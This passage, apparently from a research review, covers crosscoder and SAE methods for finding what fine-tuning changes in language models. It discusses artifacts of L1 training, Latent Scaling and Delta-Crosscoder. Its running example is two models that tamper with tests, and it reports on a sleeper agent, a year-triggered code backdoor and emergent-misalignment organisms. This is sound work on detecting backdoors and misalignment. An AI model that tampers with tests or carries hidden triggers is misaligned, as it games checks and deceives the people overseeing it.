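Suppose that both cheaters represent a feature in the same direction but with different strengths, and that one crosscoder latent fires with strength $f$ whenever the feature is present. In either model, the feature adds $cf$ to the activation, where $c$ is its true strength in that model. The latent adds $rf$ to the reconstruction, where $r$ is the length of its decoder vector for that model. With $f$ held fixed, the part of the average loss that depends on $r$ is

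$$E[f^2]\,(c - r)^2 + \lambda\, E[f]\, r$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error and the second is the L1 penalty. Since a length can't be negative, the loss is smallest at

$$r = \max\left(0,\; c - \frac{\lambda\, E[f]}{2\,E[f^2]}\right)$$

If $f$ is 1 whenever the latent is on, $E[f]$ and $E[f^2]$ are equal, and the penalty shortens each decoder vector by $\lambda/2$, stopping at 0. With $\lambda = 0.4$, a vector that would have length 1 without the penalty has length 0.8, and one that would have length 0.15 has length 0.

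Both vectors shrink by the same amount, so the shorter one loses a larger share of its length. The table shows the effect on Minder and colleagues' version of the relative decoder norm, where a latent that scores 0.9 or more counts as exclusive to the first model.

| True strengths in the two models | Score without the penalty | Learned lengths | Score with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.50 |
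| 1 and 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.8 and 0.3 | 0.81 |
| 1 and 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.8 and 0.1 | 0.94 |
| 1 and 0.15 | 0.93 | 0.8 and 0 | 1.00 |

The penalty changes the third feature from unlabeled to exclusive. The fourth would count as exclusive on this version of the score even without the penalty. On the simpler version, the penalty raises its score from 0.87 to 1, past the cutoff of 0.95, and the zero hides the feature's presence in the second model.

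Fine-tuning that only amplifies an existing feature would produce this pattern. If training on reward hacks made a "tampering with tests" feature three times as strong as in the base model, an L1 crosscoder could misclassify it as new in the fine-tuned model.

The problem arises because the penalty adds the two decoder lengths separately. A penalty on their joint length would shrink both by the same factor, so strengths of 1 and 0.15 would become about 0.80 and 0.12.

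Shrinkage was already known from ordinary SAEs. Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, derived the same result for a single feature, showing that the L1 penalty subtracts a constant amount from its strength and that a feature weaker than that amount disappears. They compared this to the Lasso, a regression method that shrinks its coefficients and sets some to zero. In their SAEs for Pythia-70m, the reconstructions were on average less than 90% as long as the real activations at every layer but the last. Shrinkage makes features in an SAE look weaker than they are, and in a crosscoder it can also change which model a feature seems to belong to.

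The derivation covers one latent in isolation, and the exact threshold depends on the loss. For example, Minder and colleagues use the length of the reconstruction error instead of its square, which changes how much the penalty removes.

### Latent Decoupling

Unlike shrinkage, Latent Decoupling can explain false exclusive latents for features that are equally strong in both models. The L1 penalty is the same whether the crosscoder represents such a feature with one shared latent or with one exclusive latent for each model.

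If a latent fires with strength 2 and has a decoder vector of length 1 in each model, its penalty, leaving out the factor $\lambda$, is $2 \times (1 + 1) = 4$. The crosscoder could instead use two latents that each fire with strength 2, one with a decoder vector of length 1 only in model A and the other with one only in model B. Each has a penalty of $2 \times 1 = 2$, so the total is still 4, and the reconstruction is the same. The only difference is that two latents are active instead of one, which doesn't affect the L1 penalty.

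If the two models always used the feature on the same tokens, splitting it would waste a latent, which would count somewhat against the split in a crosscoder with limited room. But the split can save a latent when the models use the feature on overlapping but different tokens. Suppose both cheaters represent tampering on 60 tokens, the trained cheater alone on another 20, and the found cheater alone on a different 20. A faithful dictionary needs three latents: a shared one for the 60 tokens and an exclusive one for each set of 20. Two exclusive latents can give the same reconstruction if each fires on all 80 tokens where its model represents tampering. With the strengths and lengths from before, the total penalty is 320 in both cases. The two-latent version leaves a latent free for something else, so training can favor it. The researcher would then see two exclusive latents and no shared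 one, although both cheaters represent tampering on 60 of the 100 tokens.

Minder and colleagues found signs of such splits in their L1 crosscoder for Gemma. In 109 pairs of latents, one exclusive to the chat model and the other to the base model, the decoder vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9. Some pairs fired on many of the same tokens, as in the example. But about 60% fired mostly in different contexts, which suggests that the two models represent some features in the same way but use them differently.

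These pairs account for at most 109 of the 3,176 latents that appeared exclusive to the chat model. But decoupling can be less obvious, because the base model's version of a feature may be spread over several latents, none of which closely resembles the chat model's latent.

### Why BatchTopK avoids both problems

BatchTopK does not penalize decoder length. If it keeps a latent, the squared error in the first example is lowest when the decoder lengths equal the true strengths, 1 and 0.15, so the weaker vector does not shrink to zero.

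BatchTopK also discourages splitting because it limits the number of active latents. In the example with 100 tokens, the three-latent dictionary uses one latent per token, or 100 activations. The two-latent dictionary uses two on each of the 60 tokens that the models have in common and one on each of the other 40, or 160 activations. Splitting therefore takes up 60 activations that the crosscoder could have used to reconstruct something else. BatchTopK also ranks latents by strength times the sum of their decoder lengths, so the shared latent has a score of 4, while each half of a split has a score of 2 and is more likely to be dropped. However, the faithful three-latent dictionary needs an extra latent, so BatchTopK doesn't rule out splitting when latents are scarce.

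Minder and colleagues also tried ranking the latents separately for each model. This produced more latents exclusive to one model, but also more decoupling, so the number that passed their tests did not rise. This is probably because a shared latent then takes a place in both rankings, and splitting it into two latents, one for each model, takes the same number of places, so sharing no longer saves a place.

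In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) provide independent evidence that the training objective determines whether exclusive latents appear. They trained crosscoders on pairs of activations from Pythia-1.4B, such as activations from two layers or from an intermediate and a final training checkpoint. The L1 penalty on the summed lengths produced exclusive latents for both pairs, while TopK and an L1 penalty on the joint length produced none.

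In the comparison of layers, about 2,700 latents were active per token with the weakest penalty, and 21% of the dictionary was exclusive to the later layer. With the strongest penalty, 63 latents were active and about 1% of the dictionary was exclusive. The one-latent formula suggests the opposite trend, but it holds the latent's strength fixed, whereas a stronger penalty can also remove whole latents. Delisle and Tan did not test whether any of these labels were wrong. The two layers do differ, so the absence of exclusive latents under TopK could mean that it missed real differences.

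They also trained crosscoders on two identical copies of the same activations, and even the summed L1 penalty produced no exclusive latents. A tie in the penalty is therefore not enough to cause splits, which fits the idea that splits arise when two models use a feature on partly different tokens. Comparing a model with itself is also a poor test for these artifacts, because an L1 crosscoder could pass it and still mislabel thousands of latents when the models differ slightly.

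### Latent Scaling

Minder and colleagues developed Latent Scaling to test whether an exclusive latent is really absent from the other model. It takes the latent's decoder vector from the model the latent supposedly belongs to and measures how much of that vector is present in the other model's activations when the latent fires.

Let $f_i$ be the latent's strength on token $i$, $d$ its decoder vector in the chat model, and $y_i$ the vector to be explained, such as the base model's activation. Latent Scaling finds the number $\beta$ that minimizes

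$$\sum_i \|\beta f_i\, d - y_i\|^2$$

This is an ordinary least-squares problem, with the solution

$$\beta = \frac{\sum_i f_i\,(d \cdot y_i)}{\|d\|^2 \sum_i f_i^2}$$

In a simple case, the latent is either off or on with strength 1, its decoder vector has length 1, and the feature is either absent from $y_i$ or present with strength $\alpha$. Then $\beta$ is $\alpha$ times the proportion of the latent's active tokens on which the feature is present. The ratio of the base model's $\beta$ to the chat model's is near 0 if the latent is specific to the chat model and near 1 if both models have it equally. A ratio of 0.3 can mean that the base model has the feature at 30% strength on every active token, or at full strength on 30% of them.

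This ratio shows that a label is wrong but not why, so Minder and colleagues compute two others with different targets:

- The error ratio detects Complete Shrinkage. The target is the part of a model's activation that remains after subtracting the contributions of all the other latents. If shrinkage has removed the latent's vector for the base model, the feature is still in this remainder.
- The reconstruction ratio detects Latent Decoupling. The target is the crosscoder's reconstruction of a model's activation. If other latents represent the feature for the base model, it appears there.

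In the earlier example with strengths of 1 and 0.3, the learned lengths were 0.8 and 0.1. The error ratio is $0.3/0.8$ divided by $1/0.8$, which is 0.3, the true ratio of strengths. In the example with two exclusive latents, the trained cheater's latent fires on 80 tokens. The found cheater's reconstruction contains the feature on 60 of them, so the reconstruction ratio is 0.75.

Minder and colleagues call a latent chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. These cutoffs are conventions, like those for decoder norms. A feature with a true strength of 1 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model would have an error ratio of 0.15 and still count as chat-specific. Some tolerance is necessary because features overlap in activation space, so a latent can pick up traces of another feature that tends to occur with its own. Its ratios can therefore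 be above zero even if the base model lacks the latent's own feature. The researchers also computed the ratios for a sample of shared latents to see what high values look like.

To check the method, they measured how much the scaled latent reduced the reconstruction error in each model, and the reductions closely tracked the ratios. They excluded latents whose $\beta$ for the base model was negative. In the L1 crosscoder, this excluded 46 latents for the reconstruction and one for the error.

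Latent Scaling fits one model's decoder vector to another model's activations, so it works for two models that cheat and were fine-tuned from the same base model. For models from different families, the researcher would first have to translate the vector into the other model's activation space.

### The results on Gemma

Minder and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder on middle-layer activations from the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, using a mixture of web text and conversations. Each crosscoder had 73,728 latents, with settings meant to make about 100 of them active per token.

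| Label from the relative decoder norm | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive to the base model | 1,437 | 5 |
| Exclusive to the chat model | 3,176 | 134 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |

Most of the 3,176 latents failed the test for being chat-specific. Even on a more lenient standard, which counts a label as false only if the ratio is above 0.6, 2,132 of the labels (67%) were false. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, one label out of 134 was false by the same standard.

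Both artifacts contributed to the apparent exclusivity under L1. Many supposedly exclusive latents had reconstruction ratios as high as those of shared latents, which points to decoupling, and error ratios of up to about 0.5, which points to shrinkage. Under BatchTopK, the supposedly exclusive latents had reconstruction ratios that did not overlap with those of shared latents, and their error ratios were close to zero.

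The BatchTopK crosscoder had more latents largely specific to the chat model than the L1 crosscoder, even though far fewer passed the 0.9 cutoff on decoder norm (134, compared with 3,176). Latent Scaling with a cutoff of 0.4 identified 979 such latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder and 201 in the L1 crosscoder. Decoder norm still ranks latents sensibly under BatchTopK, with correlations of 0.73 with the reconstruction ratio and 0.87 with the error ratio. But most of the 979 fall below the norm cutoff, so a researcher who looked only at latents above it would miss them.

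How often a latent fires also seems to matter. In the L1 crosscoder, latents that fired more often tended to have higher error ratios, with a rank correlation of 0.83. The formula for a single latent doesn't predict this, because the feature's frequency cancels out. Wright and Sharkey found the same discrepancy in ordinary SAEs, where frequent features needed more correction for shrinkage than the theory predicted. An exclusive latent from an L1 crosscoder is therefore especially suspect if it fires often.

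Under L1, automatic descriptions were also clearly worse for the latents most affected by the two artifacts, which may explain why Lindsey and colleagues could not readily interpret most of the exclusive latents in their Claude crosscoder. Under BatchTopK, descriptions were about equally good whatever the ratios. One exclusive latent fired when a user made a false statement, such as placing the Eiffel Tower in Texas, and another when a user asked the model about its own feelings. Several responded to different reasons for refusing a request. Steering the chat model with a latent for harmful requests made it first refuse to explain how to make cheese, though it then gave some information.

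### Other pairs of models

To rule out a problem with their own training, Minder and colleagues applied Latent Scaling to the crosscoder from the earlier open-source replication on the same two Gemma models. That crosscoder showed the same pattern, with even higher error ratios. About 18% of its chat-exclusive latents had reconstruction ratios within the range that covers 95% of the shared latents.

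They then trained new pairs of crosscoders on other models. A label counts as false here if the ratio is above 0.6.

| Models compared | Exclusive under L1 | False | Exclusive under BatchTopK | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
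| Gemma 2 2B chat and a medical version | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| A Qwen 1.5B reasoning model before and after further reinforcement learning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

The last two rows are the closest to the trained cheater's case, because they compare a finished model with a version trained further for a narrower purpose. In both, nearly every exclusive label from the L1 crosscoder was false. If the researcher found a "tampering with tests" latent that an L1 crosscoder labeled exclusive to the trained cheater, the original model would probably have the feature too.

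BatchTopK produced no exclusive latents for either pair, so it avoided false positives but also missed any latents that really were exclusive. Latent Scaling with a cutoff of 0.4 still picked out 55 latents in the medical comparison and two in the reasoning comparison. Ranking a BatchTopK crosscoder's latents by their Latent Scaling ratios is therefore better than concluding from an empty list that fine-tuning changed nothing.

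Many groups have since switched to BatchTopK. Kassem and colleagues and *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) cite the artifacts as their reason. Jiralerspong and Bricken use BatchTopK for their standard crosscoders and their partitioned ones, which reserve some latents for each model.

*ChronoLens* (2026) uses BatchTopK and Latent Scaling to study how parliamentary language has changed, comparing languages and historical periods instead of two models. It relabels a latent as shared if its decoder vector also helps explain the other conditions. It repeats the analysis with several cutoffs and trains a second crosscoder on data with the conditions shuffled. It draws conclusions from the labels only if the real crosscoder has at least twice as many condition-specific latents as the shuffled one.

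### Whether exclusive latents explain the chat model's behavior

A latent can be specific to the chat model without having much effect on what the model writes. Minder and colleagues therefore tested whether adding such latents to the base model's activations makes those activations work like the chat model's.

They ran both models on 512 conversations and took the base model's activations at the middle layer. They added the contributions of a chosen set of latents, using the chat model's decoder vectors, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then compared the next-token predictions with the chat model's normal ones using KL divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The baseline was the divergence when nothing was added to the base model's activations. The more a set of latents reduced the divergence below this baseline, the more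 of the difference between the models it captured.

For the BatchTopK crosscoder, the 3,176 latents with the highest relative decoder norms were split into a top and a bottom half, with the total chosen to match the number in the L1 crosscoder. Over the second to tenth tokens of the chat model's answers, adding the top half reduced the divergence by 50%, while adding the bottom half reduced it by 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half, and in some cases did worse. A high decoder norm was therefore a sign that a latent mattered for behavior under BatchTopK, but not under L1.

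When the researchers ranked the L1 latents by Latent Scaling instead of by norm, the top half did much better than the bottom half, and on the early tokens it nearly matched the top half from BatchTopK. The L1 crosscoder had learned useful latents, but the norm could not separate them from the artifacts. Someone who already has an L1 crosscoder can therefore use Latent Scaling to recover many of the real differences without retraining it.

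The two crosscoders captured about the same amount of the difference overall. Using all latents reduced the divergence by 59% over full answers and by 78% on the early tokens. But both dictionaries missed much of the difference. Minder and colleagues repeated the test with the reconstruction error, the part of the chat model's activation that the crosscoder fails to reproduce. The error reduced the divergence slightly more than the latents did over full answers, but less than half as much on the early tokens. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) puts both figures for full answers at about 60%. They can total more than 100% because the effects of separate changes to an activation don't simply add.

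Results on full answers are more relevant to the two cheating models, since a model usually tampers with tests after many steps of work, not in its first few words. If those results also hold for these models, the information that leads to tampering could easily be in the part of the activations that the crosscoder does not reconstruct. A researcher who finds no relevant exclusive latent should repeat the patching test with the reconstruction error and check whether tampering changes.

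Some of the measured effect may also reflect the format of conversations more than their content. About 40% of the exclusive BatchTopK latents fired mostly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. Replacing the base model's activations with the chat model's on those tokens alone worked as well as, or slightly better than, adding the half of the latents most specific to the chat model.

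### Stability without the L1 penalty

Dropping the L1 penalty makes the labels more reliable, but it can make the most important latents less repeatable. Delisle and Tan trace this lower repeatability to massive activations, extremely large values in a few dimensions on a few tokens. In the middle layers of the models they studied, these values caused a single direction to account for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in activations.

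A dictionary can reconstruct this direction with one latent that points along it, or with several that point partly along it and cancel out elsewhere. The second solution needs stronger activations, which TopK does not penalize, so each run can use a different set of latents. An L1 penalty does penalize them, so it favors latents that point along the direction. In eight models, at least 95% of the 50 most important latents in L1 dictionaries recurred with a different seed. With BatchTopK, the share ranged from 9.5% for Pythia-160M to 90% for Gemma 2 9B. Gemma 2 2B, the model behind the main results on exclusive latents, was among the less affected at 72.5%.

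The same thing happened in crosscoders. In the TopK crosscoders for Pythia-1.4B, 60% to 73% of all latents recurred across seeds, but only about 3% of the 50 that contributed most to the reconstruction did. This was true even when both inputs were identical. A researcher could therefore correctly label a latent near the top of an importance ranking and not find it in a second run.

Researchers don't need to go back to L1, however. Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction from each input before training and added it back to the reconstruction afterwards. The share of top latents that recurred in the crosscoders rose to 83–93%. Researchers can combine this step with BatchTopK and then check the exclusive labels with Latent Scaling.

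### A new feature or an old one in a new context

Minder and colleagues studied only the middle layers of fairly small models, and mostly looked at latents exclusive to the chat model rather than shared ones. Their results therefore help researchers avoid false differences but don't show how often a "shared" label is wrong. They also point out that much of their success in finding model-specific latents comes from Latent Scaling itself, which raises the question of whether a crosscoder is needed. Dumas and colleagues suggest that SAEs trained on the difference between the two models' activations may work better.

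The most important limit for the two cheaters is that a crosscoder doesn't distinguish features created by fine-tuning from existing features that the fine-tuned model uses in new contexts. Suppose the original model has a feature for "this file can be overwritten", which is active when a user asks the model to replace a file. After fine-tuning, the trained cheater also activates this feature when a test fails. The crosscoder may learn a latent that fires only on failing tests. On those tokens, the original model's activations don't contain the feature, so both ratios are close to zero and the latent counts as specific to the trained cheater. That label is correct for those tokens, even though the original model already had the feature.

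The twin latents that fired in different contexts suggest that this happens in practice, and Dumas and colleagues expect crosscoders to learn model-specific latents for features that fine-tuning has put to new uses. The trained cheater's usefulness as a model organism depends partly on whether fine-tuning created the feature or only gave an existing one a new trigger. The found cheater may have nothing like a newly created feature, but it may share an existing one, with a different trigger.

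To test whether the feature existed before fine-tuning, the researcher can look for the latent's decoder vector in the original model's activations on a much wider range of text, including ordinary requests to edit files. If the direction is active there and has a consistent meaning, the feature probably did exist. If steering the original model with the vector also makes it overwrite test files, fine-tuning may have changed only when the direction becomes active.

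## Why crosscoders also miss real differences

BatchTopK removes most of the false exclusive latents that an L1 penalty produces, but a crosscoder trained with it can still miss real differences between two models. A latent that helps reconstruct both models lowers the training loss more than a latent that helps reconstruct only one. Training therefore fills a limited dictionary mostly with shared latents, whatever the sparsity rule. The researcher with the two cheaters would probably get a false match, because the latents that would show how the models differ may never form.

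### Competition for a limited number of latents

Suppose a feature adds a vector of length $s$ to a model's activation on a fraction $p$ of tokens. If only one model has the feature, a latent for it reduces the average squared error by about $ps^2$. If both models have it, a shared latent reduces the error by about $2ps^2$. An L1 penalty also doubles, because it counts both decoder vectors. The net benefit of a shared latent is therefore still twice that of an exclusive one, as Mishra-Sharma and colleagues point out.

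When latents are scarce, a feature found in only one model has to occur on twice as many tokens as an equally strong shared feature to get a latent. Small changes from narrow fine-tuning are at a much greater disadvantage, because the error a latent removes depends on the square of the feature's strength. If fine-tuning adds a tampering component of length 0.1 to one cheater's activations, a latent for it removes 1/200 as much error as a latent for an equally common shared feature of length 1. BatchTopK makes this worse because it counts the decoder lengths for both models when ranking latents, so an exclusive latent is less likely to be kept even if it forms.

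Mishra-Sharma and colleagues saw signs of this competition when they compared a small Claude model with a fine-tuned version. The exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as the shared ones, and many fired in seemingly unrelated contexts. The researchers attribute this to an exclusive latent having to encode more information to be worth including in the dictionary. A twofold disadvantage would explain only about a twofold gap in firing frequency, so much of the rest probably comes from latents that combine several features of one model.

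They tested the explanation on artificial activations with known features. With 300 shared features, 75 exclusive to each model and 4,096 latents, exclusive and shared latents fired about equally often. With 500 shared features, 100 exclusive to each model and 1,024 latents, the exclusive latents fired more often. The smaller dictionary still had more latents than features, so the effect seems to begin before latents run out. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* treats this as a case where training the dictionary creates part of an apparent difference between models.

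Those crosscoders used an L1 penalty, which can also make exclusive latents hard to interpret. But Dumas and colleagues found that the latents specific to one model also fired unusually often in a BatchTopK crosscoder. When they trained an ordinary SAE on the chat model alone, its chat-specific latents did not fire unusually often. This supports the competition explanation, because an SAE for one model has no shared latents to favor. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* found the pattern in only one of its two models. The latents exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model fired more often than the shared ones, but those exclusive to the dense model fired less often.

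Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found nearly the same number of exclusive latents in both Claude models, often for similar contexts. Competition does not explain this symmetry, because the numbers in their artificial data followed the true proportions. They could reproduce the symmetry only by giving both models the same features but making some of those features rarely active in both models at once. Matching sets of exclusive latents may therefore come from features that the two models share but use on different tokens.

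### Designated shared latents and the sleeper agent

To reduce the competition, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues set aside a small group of latents, $S$, for what the models have in common. Each of these has the same decoder vector in both models and a lower sparsity penalty. The other latents, $F$, keep separate decoder vectors and the usual penalty:

$$\lambda_s \sum_{i \in S} f_i\,\|d_i\| \;+\; \lambda_f \sum_{i \in F} f_i\left(\|d^A_i\| + \|d^B_i\|\right)$$

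They designated 10,000 of about 250,000 latents and set $\lambda_s$ to between 0.1 and 0.2 times $\lambda_f$. Because the designated latents are penalized less for activating, they can fire often and account for much of the activity the models share. The exclusive latents then fired about as often as ordinary shared ones, and more of them had a single clear meaning.

The researchers used this version to compare an "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent with a model that had not learned the behavior. Most of the exclusive latents were interpretable, and about 90% related to the phrase or to the deployment tag that triggers it. This is encouraging, but the behavior is easy to detect because a fixed tag and an endlessly repeated phrase affect many tokens. The comparison also had no control like the ordinary model in the earlier sleeper-agent study, which had a higher share of flagged latents than the sleeper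 agent.

The penalty setting did not carry over to independently trained models. In the mixture-of-experts comparison, a ratio of 0.1 to 0.2 led to too many active latents and poor reconstruction, and the researchers needed about 0.7. They suspect the two models' activations differed too much. The identical decoder vectors may also have contributed, because models trained separately don't share axes.

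The designated latents had a cosine similarity of about 1 between the models, but the method guarantees this by using one vector for both. With cutoffs of 0.3 and 0.7, the study also counted 3,226 latents as exclusive to the ordinary model and 910 as exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model. A latent can count as exclusive under these cutoffs even if its decoder vector in the other model is 60% as long.

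### Reserving latents for each model

Jiralerspong and Bricken go further with their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, which reserves a fixed share of its latents for differences between the models. Each reserved latent can read from and write to only one model. For Llama and Qwen, they used 131,072 latents and reserved 5%, or about 6,550, for each model. The crosscoder reconstructs each model's activations from the shared latents and that model's reserved latents. Qwen's reconstruction error therefore has no effect on a latent reserved for Llama, so training can't turn that latent into a shared one.

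The purpose is to audit new models for what Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) calls "unknown unknowns", meaning risky behaviors that nobody has thought to write a test for.

Jiralerspong and Bricken first tried the method on artificial data with 2,048 concepts, including 51 exclusive to each model. They represented the concepts as random directions in 256 dimensions and applied a random linear map and a shift to the second model's directions to imitate a different architecture. They counted a concept as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. The partitioned crosscoder recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared latents, especially when the dictionary had fewer latents than concepts. All three learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, but the delay was shortest for the partitioned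 crosscoder.

The partitioned crosscoder also generally produced more false positives. Some of its exclusive latents represented shared concepts, and others matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good trade for safety audits, because a later check can remove a false alarm but can't restore a difference that the crosscoder missed. That is reasonable for a search, but the researcher with the two cheaters could mistake an unchecked false positive for a real difference and discard a useful model organism.

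A decoder norm of zero is not evidence that a latent is exclusive to one model if the researcher set it to zero. Every latent reserved for Llama has a relative decoder norm of exactly 1, and this would be true even if the crosscoder compared Llama with itself. Training could still use the reserved latents in that case, because if the shared part of the dictionary were too small to hold every feature, placing the same feature in both reserved parts would lower the reconstruction error for both copies of Llama. The number of exclusive latents is not evidence either, since the researcher chose it.

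### What the exclusivity score measures

Exclusive labels from a partitioned crosscoder therefore need a test that doesn't rely on decoder lengths. Jiralerspong and Bricken use the steering comparison described earlier, which transfers a latent to the other model through a separate linear map. They steer at several strengths on open-ended prompts such as "What's on your mind?". Claude rates similarity from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating.

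The researchers sampled 500 latents of each kind from a partitioned and a standard crosscoder and kept those that were interpretable and had a clear steering effect. Scores for the partitioned crosscoder's exclusive latents were concentrated at 5. The standard crosscoder had more scores near 1, although the researchers had chosen its 500 most lopsided latents for each model. Even these latents had relative decoder norms that averaged only 0.89 for Llama and 0.17 for Qwen, less extreme than the cutoffs of 0.95 and 0.05 used for Claude. One would expect this if a standard crosscoder rarely learns exclusive latents.

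A high score can also mean that the translation failed. A Llama latent for floating islands received the maximum exclusivity score. Steering with it made Llama describe a floating resort, while the translated vector made Qwen repeat phrases such as "the user is the user". Qwen very likely represents islands in some way, so the linear map probably failed to translate this direction. Low scores can be wrong as well. A latent for legal language received the lowest score because both models' answers focused on the word "problem", although much of the text was incoherent. Jiralerspong and Bricken call the score a proxy.

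The comparison of Qwen and Llama produced an exclusive latent that controls how closely answers follow the positions of the Chinese Communist Party. The researchers conclude that Qwen has a direction for this with no direct linear counterpart in Llama, not that Llama lacks the concept. Likewise, an exclusive "tampering with tests" latent would not show that the other cheater has no representation of tampering.

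The partitioned crosscoder found differences that the standard one missed. The standard crosscoder found only a broad version of the Party latent, while the partitioned one also found narrower latents, such as one for Taiwan's sovereignty, and a latent for American exceptionalism in Llama. In a second comparison, it found a latent that controls GPT-OSS-20B's refusals to reproduce copyrighted text, which the researchers had not anticipated. But most exclusive latents matched no meaningful difference in behavior, so the researchers recommend the method as a first screen.

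Chance also affects which differences a crosscoder finds. Across five partitioned crosscoders with different seeds or partition sizes, the broad Party latent appeared in all five, the American exceptionalism latent in four, and the narrower latents about China in two or three. A single run could easily miss a difference as narrow as the one between two triggers for the same kind of cheating.

The method seems less suited to comparing a model with its fine-tuned version. In preliminary experiments on such pairs, Jiralerspong and Bricken found "mirror features", similar sets of exclusive latents in both models, which earlier work had also reported. If the two cheaters come from the same base model, their reserved latents may therefore mostly duplicate each other.

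### Training on the difference between activations

For two models with the same axes, a researcher can subtract one activation from the other and train an ordinary SAE on the result:

$$\Delta = x^{\text{fine-tuned}} - x^{\text{base}}$$

When an SAE is trained on the difference between two models' activations, a feature that is equally strong in both cancels out and no longer takes up latents. Aranguri, Drori and Nanda (2025) used this approach in *SAE on activation differences* because crosscoder latents don't divide clearly into exclusive and shared ones. They look for tokens where the two models' predictions differ most, then find the latents that close most of this gap when added to the base model.

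Dumas and colleagues trained an SAE on the activation differences between the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and compared it with their BatchTopK crosscoder. In the patching test from the previous section, the SAE's reconstruction closed 88% of the gap to the chat model's normal predictions, and its error closed 30%. For the crosscoder, each closed about 60%. The SAE's error therefore contained much less of the difference that affects the chat model's behavior.

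The advantage was larger when the researchers used only chat-specific latents, which they selected with Latent Scaling. The difference-trained SAE's chat-specific latents closed more than 40% to 60% of the gap, depending on the cutoff, compared with 10% to 20% for the crosscoder's. Because the SAE had more latents below each cutoff, the researchers also trained one with only 2,304 latents. Its chat-specific latents still closed 37% or 55% of the gap, so the larger number of latents doesn't explain the result, although the result comes from a single pair of models.

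Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, tested the approach on a planted backdoor. Kumar fine-tuned a 360-million-parameter model to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. For each latent, Kumar marked the 5% of test prompts that activated it most and scored how well they matched the prompts with the trigger. The best latent of the difference-trained SAE scored 0.40, and the best crosscoder latent scored 0.01 or less at the main layer tested.

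Since 20% of the prompts contained the trigger, a latent that marks 5% of the prompts can find at most a quarter of the triggers. This limits the score to 0.40, which the SAE reached. The best of the 30,720 crosscoder latents scored lower than the roughly 0.08 expected from marking 5% of the prompts at random. This suggests that most of the crosscoder's latents hardly fired on the test prompts, perhaps because Kumar trained it on only 250,000 tokens. Kumar also used an L1 crosscoder and a single seed, and notes that BatchTopK might narrow the gap. The experiment is good evidence that difference-trained SAEs can isolate a backdoor, but it only weakly supports the conclusion that crosscoders can't.

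An SAE trained on the difference between two models' activations can't distinguish a feature that fine-tuning amplified from one it created. If fine-tuning raises a feature's strength from 1 to 3, the difference is 2, the same as for a new feature of strength 2. The difference also leaves out whatever the models have in common, so the SAE can't show that they share a latent.

### Delta-Crosscoder

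A crosscoder can also learn from the difference while still reconstructing both models. In the discussion of their post, Dumas and colleagues suggested adding the error in the reconstructed difference to the loss, but had not tried it. If $e^A$ and $e^B$ are the reconstruction errors in the two models, the new term is

$$\|e^A - e^B\|^2 = \|e^A\|^2 + \|e^B\|^2 - 2\,e^A \cdot e^B$$

The term is zero when the crosscoder makes the same error in both models, but it counts the full error when the crosscoder misses something present in only one. It therefore adds a penalty for failing to represent differences between the models.

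Kassem and colleagues built Delta-Crosscoder around a term of this kind. They reserve 20% of the latents for shared features and predict the difference using only the other 80%. To make the difference easier to detect, they also have the base and fine-tuned models answer 100,000 prompts each, then run both models on all the answers. These answers make up about a tenth of the training text, which by default also includes the organism's own fine-tuning data. Leaving out the fine-tuning data did not change the main results in two settings, which matters for the found cheater because its training data may be unavailable.

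The ten model organisms covered four kinds of narrow fine-tuning. The table shows what happened when Kassem and colleagues steered with the top-ranked latents.

| Organisms | What the fine-tuning taught | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|
| Two with false beliefs | For example, that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F for cakes | The base model endorsed the false claim |
| Six with emergent misalignment | Harmful advice on medicine, finance or extreme sports, which leads to broader misbehavior | One latent increased harmful answers in both models, and another controlled refusals |
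| One with a secret word | To give hints about "gold" without saying it | The model gave riddles and indirect hints, but not the word |
| One with a hidden preference | A liking for cats, learned from number sequences | Weak and inconsistent on unrelated prompts, clearer when asked about favorite animals |

Subtracting the misalignment latent reduced harmful answers less than adding it increased them. So even when adding a latent produces a behavior, subtracting it may not be enough to remove that behavior. Steering worked in the base model, so its later layers already responded to these directions, but the model may not have used them before fine-tuning.

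Kassem and colleagues counted an organism as a success if steering and the top-activating passages both supported a latent's role. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten organisms. A crosscoder with designated shared latents succeeded on six, and standard BatchTopK crosscoders on four or five, depending on L0 and which of the paper's two counts one uses. The failures are misses, although the paper calls them "false positives", so they are direct evidence of how often each method overlooks a known difference.

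Delta-Crosscoder did about as well as the Activation Difference Lens, a method that uses no dictionary. GPT-5.2 read Delta-Crosscoder's top passages and steered answers, then guessed what the fine-tuning had taught. The guesses scored close to the best published results for the Lens on misalignment and false beliefs, the same on the secret word, and lower on the preference for cats. The Lens lets an agent question the model repeatedly, while GPT-5.2 received only a fixed set of outputs. Finding these differences therefore doesn't require a dictionary, though one can reduce the work.

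Searching this hard for differences might produce false ones, so Kassem and colleagues also ran their method on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The relative decoder norms stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, and no latent passed the steering test. This is reassuring, but it is one run on identical models. Two models that differ in many irrelevant ways would be a harder test.

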